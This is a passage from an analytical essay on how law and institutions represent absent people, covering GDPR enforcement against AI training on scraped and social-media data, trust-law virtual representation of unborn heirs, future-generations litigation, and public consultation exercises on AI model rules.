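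If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests waiting between collecting data and training on it, running media campaigns, and offering an unconditional opt-out. An unconditional opt-out would improve on the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which requires a person to give reasons relating to her own situation and lets the company refuse if it has compelling grounds. These measures help only people who find out about the collection. The woman with the divorce would benefit more from another EDPB suggestion, leaving particularly intrusive websites out of the collection.

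The EDPB also warned that scrapers may use the Article 14 exemption only if they fully meet its conditions. The 2025 guidance from France's regulator, the CNIL, is more accommodating. It lets a developer that cannot contact people put general information on its website, and one with a great many sources may describe them by category or name a few typical ones. Readers can then learn that the developer used public forums, but not whether it used theirs. Readers of Clearview's advertisements had much the same difficulty. The CNIL also expects scrapers to avoid websites that use technical signals to refuse them. This protects people who know nothing about scraping, but it leaves the choice to the website's owner, who may be thinking about traffic or licensing fees.

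### What Meta told its users, and whom it did not tell

Meta told Ireland's regulator in March 2024 that it wanted to train AI on public posts by adults in Europe. The Irish authority is Meta's lead regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta planned to start that June but paused after regulators and consumer groups objected. It announced a revised plan on 14 April 2025.

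Meta's users got much better notice than Clearview's class did. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta sent specific notifications to all its users in both years, made its objection form easier to use, and gave people longer to decide. They had about six weeks before training began. Regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg also warned users, Euronews (2025) reported. An Icelandic public notice on Ísland.is told readers that the processing would count as approved if they did not object. Meta did not legally need their approval, but the notice described the practical effect well enough.

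The Cologne court refused to stop the training, but found that users could have expected their posts to be used for it only if they made them since 26 June 2024, the original starting date. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, preferred a date eleven months later. For older posts, the judges relied on users' ability to object. They accepted that an ordinary user could hardly assess how AI systems work, but said that anyone in doubt could opt out.

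That reasoning does not cover people who appear in someone else's posts. Suppose a woman writes publicly about her neighbour's cancer treatment, and the neighbour has never had a Facebook account. Meta's notice went to the woman who posted, and only she could make the post private or object to the use of her account's data. Schools, nurseries and clubs could not use the objection form for their pages, so a child in a nursery's public photograph depended on the staff to take it down or hide it. The court acknowledged that such people could not prevent the use of their data. It allowed the training anyway because it thought the effect on them was small, given that the posts were already public, Meta would remove some identifying details, and facts about one person would probably be lost in the mass of data.

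The neighbour's illness raised another problem, since the GDPR generally forbids using health data. It makes an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but the neighbour had not done so. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges decided that the ban would apply only after its "activation" by a removal request from him. They took the idea from a European judgment about search engines. The comparison is weak, because a search engine can stop showing a page soon after he complains, whereas the judges recognised that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told them that it would leave such data out of later training, so that the information would fade.

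In these emergency proceedings, Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The judges also said that full proceedings might require referring a question to the EU's Court of Justice. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) nonetheless described the reasoning as an important point of reference for any company that wants to train AI on customers' data.

Objecting was still confusing in October 2026, when changes to Meta's terms for business accounts alarmed many artists and small firms. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes users who filled in the form, gave their reasons and received an email accepting the objection. Cole's own attempts, from an American account made to appear to be in London and then Belgium, ended in an error page. She also wrongly states that the GDPR requires explicit consent, which would make an objection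 form unnecessary.

### The campaign Italy ordered

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to use a media campaign to inform people whom no user notification would reach. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some customers' names, email addresses and partial card details to other users. The Garante opened an inquiry, recounted in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024), and temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April on conditions that included an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May. It later accused OpenAI of not carrying out the campaign.

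In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a larger information campaign. OpenAI would have to inform the public for six months on radio and television, in newspapers and online, using content the Garante had approved in advance. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) describes it as a campaign about AI model training. The campaign was the closest European counterpart to the notice by publication that American judges order, and someone who had never opened ChatGPT might have learned from it that a developer could be using data about her.

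OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the campaign, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The fine was suspended only after OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the wrong regulator had made it. OpenAI had no European base when the alleged violations began, so the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024. But on 15 February, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as the company's European establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, even for violations that had already ended.

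The Court of Rome annulled the Data Protection Authority's order because of where OpenAI had opened an office, without considering whether the company had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as equivalent in practice to losing on the merits. The Italian public lost six months of information as a result of the annulment. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI that any European authority had taken.

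### Asking people before the processing starts

The GDPR also provides for consultation. A company that plans high-risk processing must first write an impact assessment, and under Article 35(9) it must "where appropriate" seek the views of data subjects or their representatives. It need not do so at the expense of commercial interests or security. Under 2017 guidance from European regulators, companies can seek these views through surveys or by putting questions to staff representatives. A company should record its reasons if it goes against the views it receives, or if it decides not to seek them, for instance because doing so would reveal its business plans.

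Article 35(9) is the nearest thing in the GDPR to representation before a decision. But it does not define "representative", and nobody checks whether the representatives a company picks have a conflict of interest. Employees are the easiest group to consult because many already have a union or works council, while the people in a scraped dataset have no such body.

There seems to be no reliable count of how often companies consult anyone, partly because they do not have to publish their assessments. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that Irish supermarkets and convenience stores had carried out 215 assessments in three years, but does not give the number that involved customers or staff. In Meta's case, the Commission mentioned an updated assessment and feedback from other regulators, but no consultation with users or the people in their posts.

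A company that skips the interviews risks little. The Cologne court held that training on personal data can be lawful even if the developer never carried out a required impact assessment, although a regulator may fine the developer. Leaving out only the interviews is therefore unlikely to make the training unlawful.

The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must complete it before they first use certain high-risk systems. They have to describe the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", the harm those people might suffer, the human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong, and report the results to a regulator. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted most of them to involve representatives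 of the affected groups as far as possible, with six weeks for outside bodies to respond. In the final law, involving representatives appears only in the preamble, as something organisations "could" do. A benefits office can therefore list people who read the local language badly as a group at risk without talking to any of them. The duty falls on whoever uses the system, so a developer deciding how to train a model does not have to do the assessment.

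### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the GDPR would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object in return. Developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data and to remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in but would have to keep it out of the model's output.

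For the neighbour with cancer, that might be better than the Cologne ruling, because the developer would have to act before he asked. The stronger right to object would not help him until he learned of the training. The proposed package leaves the Article 14 exemption and Article 35(9) unchanged. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, do not appear to have adopted these GDPR changes by early December 2026.

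The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment was due to start in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the two institutions agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules, which the assessment depends on, until December 2027.

### A regulator in place of the absent

Critics of this system argue that a right to object is useless to people who do not know there is anything to object to. The Bisnode figures support this argument, since one in eight people objected when told about the processing by email. Defenders reply that a regulator oversees the use of everyone's data, including that of people who have not been notified, and has expertise and powers that no individual has.

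LinkedIn's plan to train AI on its European members' data is good evidence for the defenders. The company told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) about the plan in March 2025 and intended to start training that November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn agreed to use less data from a shorter period, improve its measures for excluding under-18s, and filter out potentially sensitive material such as trade union content. Members could also opt out in their settings, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*. The cuts to the data protect everyone whose posts fell outside the new limits, including members who never read the notice. Justice Jackson relied on this kind of shared benefit in *Mullane*, and here it came before the training instead of years afterwards.

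The same regulator, the Data Protection Commission, is responsible for many of the largest technology companies in Europe. In 2025 it had a budget of €29.12 million, about six and a half cents for each person in the EU, and 295 staff at the end of the year. It received 16,160 new cases, 45 per cent more than the year before, and closed 11,734. It attributes part of the extra work to people using AI to write their complaints. It can still be forceful. It fined TikTok €530 million that year over transfers of data to China, and it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI. But its growing backlog will make it hard to look for harms that nobody has reported.

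The regulator also negotiates in private, with no fairness hearing where anyone could object. The Irish regulator announced that it "has not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's AI training, but that it saw no need to intervene further for the time being. Members cannot tell from this whether the use of their data is legal. The Cologne judges were somewhat reassured that the Irish regulator had not prohibited Meta's training. If a court treats a regulator's restraint as support when the regulator does not mean it as approval, a company can go ahead without anyone having fully decided whether the training is legal.

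People who know about a case can press a regulator to act. noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints across Europe, lists 890 cases, 408 of them still pending. A person whose complaint is ignored or rejected can take the regulator to court. Someone who does not know that a developer has her data will never complain, so she cannot use this route. She cannot replace the regulator either.

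## People not yet born and the legitimacy of unchosen representatives

A person who does not know that a developer has her data may still find out and complain, but someone who will be born in 2060 cannot, and no regulator can ask her what she wants. Courts that supervise family trusts have dealt with unborn beneficiaries for centuries, because wills often leave property to grandchildren before anyone knows how many there will be.

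### Seven grandchildren and any others

Ezekiel Hale, a Massachusetts manufacturer, died in 1881. His will gave several relatives a yearly income for life and told his trustees to keep the rest of his estate invested until the last of those relatives died, when his grandchildren would divide it. The estate included about 190 acres on the edge of Chicago, worth some $700,000, which Hale had bought as a speculation. The land earned nothing, and the growing city was charging the land's owners for new streets and sewers. One year's charges came to nearly $30,000, and future charges looked likely to equal the land's value. The youngest relative with a life income was 45, so the grandchildren would probably have to wait at least 25 years.

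In *Hale v. Hale* (1893), trustees asked a court for permission to sell property because the will gave them no power to do so. All seven living grandchildren were parties to the case, but more might be born before the estate was divided. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the sale and held that it would bind any later grandchildren too, because their rights would be identical to those of the seven. Under this doctrine, which lawyers call virtual representation, a court treats someone who is present as standing in for someone who is absent because both have the same interest in the question. The court borrowed its reasoning from an English treatise: "It is the interest which the court is considering", and the owner matters only as the interest's guardian.

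A grandchild born later would reduce her brothers' and sisters' shares, so they could hardly have represented her in a dispute over who counted as a grandchild. But all the grandchildren stood to gain from a larger estate. Selling the land may have been a mistake, since some of it was in Lake View, which became a dense and expensive part of Chicago. If so, the seven living grandchildren lost money along with any born later.

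Judges also had a practical reason for the rule. If nobody could bind the unborn, nobody could safely sell such land until every possible heir had been born. Lord Redesdale, an early nineteenth-century Irish judge, called it "the settled rule of courts of equity, and of necessity", in a passage reprinted in Hall Approved's *Copland's Executors v. Copland*.

### Parents who stood to gain

General Duncan McArthur of Ohio, who died in 1839, also left land in trust for his grandchildren, to be divided when the youngest turned 21. That July his eldest son, Allen, asked a court to declare the will invalid, which would have given the land to the general's heirs, mainly Allen and his siblings. Allen's brother and sisters admitted everything he alleged. The three executors, whose job was to protect the trust, resigned one after another.

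The last of them resigned on 22 October. On the same day, the court appointed a guardian ad litem for each minor grandchild, usually the child's own parent. These guardians neither supported nor disputed Allen's claims. A jury then rejected the will, and the family divided the land and sold some of it.

Allen's children, born later, sued for their shares and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *McArthur v. Scott* (1885). The earlier judgment did not bind them, and they could recover land even from buyers who had not known about their claim. The Court held that a case like this needs parties who can ensure a fair trial for everyone, and that the trustees should have been among them. Grandchildren had been present in court, as in *Hale*, but the adults speaking for them would own the land outright if the grandchildren lost.

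The two cases also differed in what the unborn stood to lose. The Hale grandchildren would get money in place of land, while the McArthur grandchildren would get nothing from the trust. *Elmore v. Galligher* (1921) generalized this distinction. Under it, judges should be stricter about who represents the unborn when a ruling would extinguish their property than when it would only change its form.

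Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. Section 304, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest*, lets one person represent and bind another who is unborn, or whose identity is unknown and cannot reasonably be discovered. The two must have "a substantially identical interest" in the particular question and no conflict between them. The section applies only to trusts, but its description of unknown people would also fit those whose faces are in Clearview's database.

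If nobody suitable is available, section 305 lets a court appoint a representative who may "give consent" for the unborn, according to the Maine Legislature's *Appointment of representative*. A guardian ad litem traditionally acts only within a lawsuit, but this representative can act without one. The code uses a new title to mark the difference, according to its official commentary, quoted by JD Supra.

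Section 305 also lets the representative consider benefits to living family members. This can be sensible, because a child may gain more from parents who are not fighting over a trust than from a slightly larger inheritance. But the McArthur parents could have made the same argument, since their future children would grow up on the land. A future claims representative in a bankruptcy does not have this freedom, because the representative must have undivided loyalty to future claimants.

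American courts do not bind an absent person to the result of a lawsuit merely because someone with the same interest took part in it. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), an aircraft enthusiast sued the government for records about an old plane and lost. A friend with the same lawyer then sued for the same records, and the Supreme Court let his case continue. Resnik (2011) describes the ruling as a refusal to use "virtual" representation to block a second person's suit. The friend could speak for himself, so Lord Redesdale's argument from necessity did not apply.

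### Forests, carbon and a Welsh motorway

Trust cases concern known families and property that can be priced. Public decisions can affect everyone who will ever live in a country, and it is much less clear who shares those people's interests.

In 1990, a group of Filipino children and their parents sued the country's environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to make him cancel all existing logging licences and stop issuing new ones. The children claimed to "represent their generation as well as generations yet unborn", according to the judgment, *Oposa vs. Factoran* (1993). A trial judge dismissed the case. The Philippine Supreme Court reinstated it and had "no difficulty" in ruling that the children could sue for succeeding generations, as University College Cork's *Oposa v Factoran* records. The court reasoned that by asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were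 also performing their duty to protect that right for people born later, according to ESCR-Net's summary, *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al*.

The judgment cancelled no licences, and the plaintiffs never took the case to trial. It mattered mostly as a precedent. Since 2010, Philippine court rules have let any citizen enforce environmental laws on behalf of generations not yet born.

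Marvic Leonen, a judge of the same court, objected to this idea in a 2014 case about a damaged reef. If a self-appointed representative loses, the judgment might bind people who never had a chance to argue and who might not all want the same thing. He would allow such suits only when a catastrophe was imminent and nobody in the represented group could have an opposing interest. This worry is serious in a forest case, because a government could defend logging much as the Hale trustees defended selling their land, by promising to invest the proceeds for later generations, and some people in 2090 might prefer good schools to old trees. The best answer is that logging a virgin forest is irreversible, unlike selling land, since the invested proceeds can be used to buy land again.

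The German Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar result without letting anyone sue for the unborn. A 2019 law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, but said too little about what would happen afterwards. Teenagers, residents of the German coast and others filed complaints. Environmental associations joined them, but the court denied the associations standing, according to Mondaq's *Reshaping climate change law*.

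The living complainants won on the basis of their own freedom. Clean Energy Wire (2021) quotes the court's finding that the law would "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030". Someone aged 15 in 2021 would be 24 when those burdens arrived, and might face drastic restrictions on how she could live. In its *Guiding principles* (2021), the court also recognised that the state may have a duty under "objective law" to protect future generations. Such a duty binds the state even though no unborn person holds a right that somebody could enforce for her.

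This ruling had a quick effect because a constitutional court can strike down legislation. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's Decision on the Climate Change Act* (Bodle and Sina, 2021) explains that the court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to amend the law. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

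A teenager can represent people born a few years after her well, because the same restrictions would affect them all, but she is a poor representative for people in 2150. A measure that prevents flooding then but costs her money now would not benefit her.

Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner to represent people not yet born, after consulting the Welsh parliament. The commissioner can review whether public bodies are protecting the ability of later generations to meet their needs, demand information, and publish recommendations. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Reviewing how public bodies protect future generations* calls the review power one of the office's strongest and gives as an example a review of how public bodies buy goods and services. The commissioner cannot veto decisions, but a public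 body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or prefers another course.

Wales's first Future Generations Commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and the environmental damage it would cause, even though a planning inspector had recommended building it. Howe may have influenced him, but the cost alone might have been enough. Her office had the same weakness as the talc bankruptcy, where the company proposed its own opponent, since Welsh ministers choose the commissioner who will criticise their decisions.

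### The argument in premises

These arrangements rest on much the same argument, though judges and legislators rarely spell it out:

1. People affected by a decision are owed a say in it.
2. Some of them cannot have one.
3. Someone who shares their interests and has no conflict with them can stand in.
4. That person's agreement therefore carries weight on their behalf.

The second premise is obviously true of the unborn, but political philosophers have found difficulties with the others.

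The first is known as the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. But Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, showed that the principle is circular if "affected" means affected by the decision actually made. Suppose a town is voting on whether to build an incinerator near a village. If the town builds it, the villagers will breathe the smoke and should have had a vote, but if it doesn't, they are unaffected and should not have had one. Their right to vote therefore depends on the result, which may itself depend on whether they vote.

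Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. This removes the circularity but gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's is the only coherent reading of the principle, and that it leaves the principle unable to serve its original purpose of setting boundaries between democratic communities.

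The main alternative to the all-affected principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to the resulting laws. This may also include people not yet born, since a statute passed today may still apply to people born in forty years. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with the best version of this alternative and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

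It is also unclear how much of a say the unborn should get. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, notes that some supporters of the principle want everyone affected to have an equal chance to take part, while others want influence in proportion to what each person has at stake. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, about 13 billion people will be born in the next century, more than are alive today. If each counted equally, their representative could outvote the living on any decision that affected everyone. Few people would accept that, so the first premise works better as a duty to consider people's interests than as a right to a share of the votes.

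### Representatives whom nobody chose

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point for testing the third premise. Pitkin examined two common explanations of why one person may act for another. The first is that the represented authorized the representative beforehand, as voters do in an election. The second is that the representative must answer to them afterwards, as a politician does at the next election. People not yet born can neither authorize a representative nor hold one to account when the decision is made. The McArthur grandchildren did eventually hold somebody to account, but only after more than forty years.

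Pitkin thought both accounts incomplete, because a politician can win an election and still ignore her voters. In her view, representing people means acting in their interests while remaining responsive to them. She also thought the people represented must be able to judge and act for themselves, and that otherwise the relationship is closer to caring for a child. A Welsh commissioner cannot respond to the wishes of people who have none yet. The Act describes the office as a guardian, which seems a better word than "representative".

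Pitkin also discusses an older, political meaning of virtual representation. In the eighteenth century, Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but Edmund Burke thought that members from other trading towns could speak for its interests. The British government made a similar claim about the American colonists, who rejected it. Burke believed that such representation would not last unless some people with the same interest had chosen their own representatives. The living Hale grandchildren partly met his condition, since they belonged to the group and could protest, but no one who will be born in 2150 can protest now.

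Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treats representation as something people assert and others accept or reject. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many Africans who had no voice and had not asked him to. On Saward's account, the fact that nobody elected Bono does not settle the matter, because the people he claims to speak for can endorse his claim, mock it or put forward somebody else.

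This works well for the Facebook users whom a German consumer centre tried to protect from AI training, because those who disagreed could at least say so in public, but it works badly for the unborn, who cannot. Filipino newspapers, judges and voters could accept the Oposa children's claim to represent future generations, but they were the claim's audience, not the unborn people it covered. If everyone alive approves of a representative for future generations, she may be doing the job well, or she may be asking very little of the living.

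The third premise is therefore sound in a case like *Hale*, where living people will bear the same loss, but it is weaker when the representative's only link to the absent is her sincerity or job title.

### Why a representative's agreement is not consent

Even a perfect representative's agreement is not the consent of the people she represents. An adult heir may give her inheritance to a friend for no good reason, and her consent alone makes the gift valid. No court should let an unborn heir's representative do the same, because the representative may agree only to what can be defended on its merits. Similarly, an unconscious man's medical need can justify operating on him without any claim that he consented.

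The Illinois judges in *Hale* took this approach by requiring strict proof of every fact needed to justify binding the children who were parties, whatever the adults in the case admitted. Professor Owen Fiss described the right of absent people in similar terms, as "not a day in court but the right to have one's interest adequately represented". Issacharoff's *Assembling Class Actions* (2013) quotes him to explain how a court can bind people who never took part. Burch's *Adequately Representing Groups* distinguishes whether a representative is legitimate from whether she does the job adequately. Establishing either one does not show whether the absent person agreed.

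The Uniform Trust Code allows a representative to "give consent" for an unborn person. Legally, this means she cannot undo the transaction later merely because nobody asked her. The rule protects buyers and trustees who need the matter settled, but the representative's consent is not evidence of what she would have wanted.

A representative is useful even if the judge has to examine the merits anyway, as the McArthur case shows. No one in that courtroom wanted to defend the will, so the jury heard no serious argument for it. A representative can bring evidence, question experts and bargain for better terms where several outcomes would be defensible. The fourth premise is true in the limited sense that her agreement is evidence that somebody with a reason to object looked carefully and found the terms acceptable.

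### A choice that changes who will exist

Representing people in the distant future also raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose a country must choose whether to use up a cheap natural resource or conserve it. Using it up makes life more comfortable for two centuries and much harder afterwards. The choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. After two centuries, there may be nobody alive who would also have existed under the other policy.

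A woman born in 2240, after the country has used up the resource, might have a life that is hard but worth living. She could not say that the decision made her worse off, because if the country had conserved the resource, she would never have been born. The same is true of everyone else alive in her time. The decision still seems wrong, but no particular person appears to be its victim.

If a representative persuades the country to conserve, the people she was trying to protect will not exist, and others will live in their place. She must therefore represent whoever will be alive in 2240, without knowing who they are. Trust law already does something similar, since Hale's will left property to "my grand-children" without naming them. The English treatise's advice to consider the interest and not its owner is especially useful when the owner's identity depends on the decision.

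Several duties remain despite the non-identity problem. Parfit argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. On this view, conserving resources is the better choice, though the duty to conserve is not owed to anyone in particular. This principle is much harder to extend to choices that also change how many people will live.

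A second duty concerns rights. If the country buries toxic waste carelessly and it poisons a girl in 2240, she can complain of being poisoned, even if she would not have been born without that policy. Parfit replied that such a person might be glad of the policy and willing to waive the complaint. Some people may be, but this girl has not waived hers, and a representative cannot waive it for her.

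The problem also doesn't affect duties to existing people. The German teenagers and Filipino children were already alive when they sued. A child exposed to a chemical by her parents' employer also already exists, and a developing fetus is already the particular individual whom the exposure might affect. The sooner a decision has effects, the more of the people affected will exist whatever is decided. A claim that someone will be worse off in 2035 is usually straightforward, but a claim about effects in 2240 may have to be about worse lives, violated rights, or both.

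### Exit, voice and loyalty

The unborn lack what class action scholars, borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, call exit and voice. Hirschman observed in 1970 that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and that loyalty affects which they choose. *The Negotiation Class* applies this scheme to class actions, where members can opt out, object in court, or go along with the case and rely on adequate representation.

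John Coffee, a professor at Columbia, thinks being able to leave a class action protects its members best. In *Class Action Accountability* (2000), he treats a damages class as a collection of individuals whose autonomy the law should protect. Members who leave reduce the settlement and so the lawyers' fee, which gives the lawyers a reason to serve the class well. In *Litigation Governance* (2010), Coffee acknowledges that only about 0.2 per cent of members opted out in one large study, but he shows that well-informed members can gain by leaving. CalPERS, a Californian pension fund, left a class action against AOL Time Warner and received $117.7 million, by its own estimate 17 times what it would have got by staying. In a case against the telecoms company Qwest, the investors who left got $411 million in total, more than the $400 million the class received.

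Pension funds have lawyers and large losses, so they can use exit much more effectively than most people. Unborn people cannot use it at all, and no lawyer loses a fee by failing to satisfy them.

Other scholars would give class members more say. Litwak (2026) proposes that judges count class members' participation when deciding whether a lawyer represents them adequately, and that lawyers work with grassroots organisations. Almendares (2023) had argued the opposite, that members would rather leave matters to the lawyer than practise class action democracy. Both assume that members could take part if they wanted to. When the people missing are not yet born, more participation by the living can make things worse for them. The McArthur family had plenty of say, and all of the adults used it to help break the trust.

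Samuel Issacharoff, a law professor at New York University, treats class actions as a form of government. In some old English cases, the representative already held an office, as when the mayor of York sued over fishing rights on behalf of the city's residents. A million consumers have no such officeholder, so a modern judge has to create the representative's authority. In *The Governance Problem in Aggregate Litigation*, Issacharoff (2013) argues that the usual political theories do not explain this authority well, since class members have neither elected their leaders nor made a contract with them. He relies instead on rules that keep the lawyers faithful to the class, such as the rule in *Amchem* against representing groups that want different things from the same settlement.

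This account fits the unborn better than Coffee's does, because they have no present choices for the law to protect. Governments can also create an office like that of York's mayor for the unborn, as Wales did, but this alone does not ensure that the officeholder will be loyal to them.

People not yet born can neither leave an arrangement nor object to it, so their only protection is their representative's loyalty, which other people must check for them. The best check is a living person who would lose as much as they would from a bad deal, because she has her own reason to resist it. If there is no such person, someone other than the opposing side should choose the representative, and whoever approves the deal should require proof that it is fair rather than rely on the representative's agreement.

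Even these safeguards can fail, so it matters whether people can correct the result later. Allen McArthur's children could recover their shares because the land was still there in 1885. A court cannot restore a virgin forest for people born after it was cut down. An unchosen representative therefore has a much better claim to agree to the sale of land for a fair price than to the loss of something later generations could not replace.

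## Representing absent people inside a developer's decisions

A developer cannot undo the decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can copy and alter the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. A representative for the people affected therefore has to start work before the release. Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave, and researchers have designed ways to consult people about training data.

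### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers, but its own employees had written it. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that sorted them into two groups by opinion. The organisers dropped rules that divided the groups and merged similar ones. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own. The two lists shared about half their ideas.

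Anthropic then trained two small research models, one on each list. People found them equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias, especially about disability, on a standard test.

The company had not promised to adopt any of this. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) have since replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer explanation of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They thank colleagues and outside reviewers, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped. Nobody chose these experts to speak for the public. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the new text also ranks the company's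 instructions above those of its business customers and users. This ranking leaves out people who appear only in the training data, since they give Claude no instructions.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying the Spec. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals and, after an internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

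Neither exercise covered which data to train on or whether to release a model, and both companies kept the final say. Anthropic also accepted only participants who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because people in its pilots were confused and wrote off-topic rules. This screening was a sensible way to get usable answers, but it excluded the people least likely to know that a developer has their data.

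### Random citizens and voting rules

A citizens' assembly teaches people about the subject instead of screening them out. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" to decide whether companies may use personal data for a given purpose. A regulator or a company would request one, and a neutral body such as a data protection authority would run it. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then choose 30 to 200 members by lottery from those willing to take part, so that the members match the population. The members of a consent assembly would hear from companies and independent experts, then accept the use, reject it or set conditions. Groups with particular risks could have their own assemblies, much as courts create subclasses.

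One imagined case concerns a start-up that wants to buy photographs from online platforms to train an image generator. Some users have deleted their accounts, and some of the people pictured never had one. An assembly that includes people who never used the platforms refuses to allow the purchase. The example shows how the process might work, but not what real people would decide, since nobody has held such an assembly.

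The assembly's decision would not be binding, but regulators and companies would have to explain any departure from it, and individuals could opt out of it. Kyi and colleagues also suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support. In an assembly of 100, 26 members could block any recommendation. The effect of this rule depends on the default. It protects a worried minority if a company needs the assembly's approval to use the data, but if the company may go ahead unless the assembly objects, 26 supporters can defeat 74 opponents.

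Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining people's preferences into one decision. They would divide training data into types, such as news, medical forums and photographs. Each person or group affected would say what share of the training set each type should have, and a voting rule would combine the answers. Those affected could also vote to exclude a type, or set limits that a finished model must meet before anyone may use it.

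The rule for combining groups' preferences affects how much a group gains by exaggerating. Suppose five groups propose limits on how often a model may reveal a private fact in 10,000 test questions, and they answer 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12. The average is 4 and the median, the middle answer, is 2. If the last group says 42, the average rises to 10 but the median stays at 2. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based rules for this reason. They also want systems to meet a "participation" test, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent.

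They have not tried any of this on a real system. Their model excludes the developer from voting because the developer ultimately decides how the system works. They also leave open who should vote and how much each vote should count. These are the hardest questions for absent people, because a rule can treat all the voters fairly and still ignore anyone left out of the vote.

### Language models that answer for people

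Recruiting and teaching an assembly takes months, so some researchers have tried using language models as stand-ins. A digital twin is a model that predicts a person's answer to a new question from her earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes and compared each twin's answers with the real person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, they scored the twin's answer as 0.83 accurate.

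| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own guess) | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Age, income, politics and other basic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the twins slightly better at distinguishing between people than basic facts did, but hardly any more accurate. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins predicted the average person's view about as well as a random sample of ten people would, so a developer could ask ten people instead.

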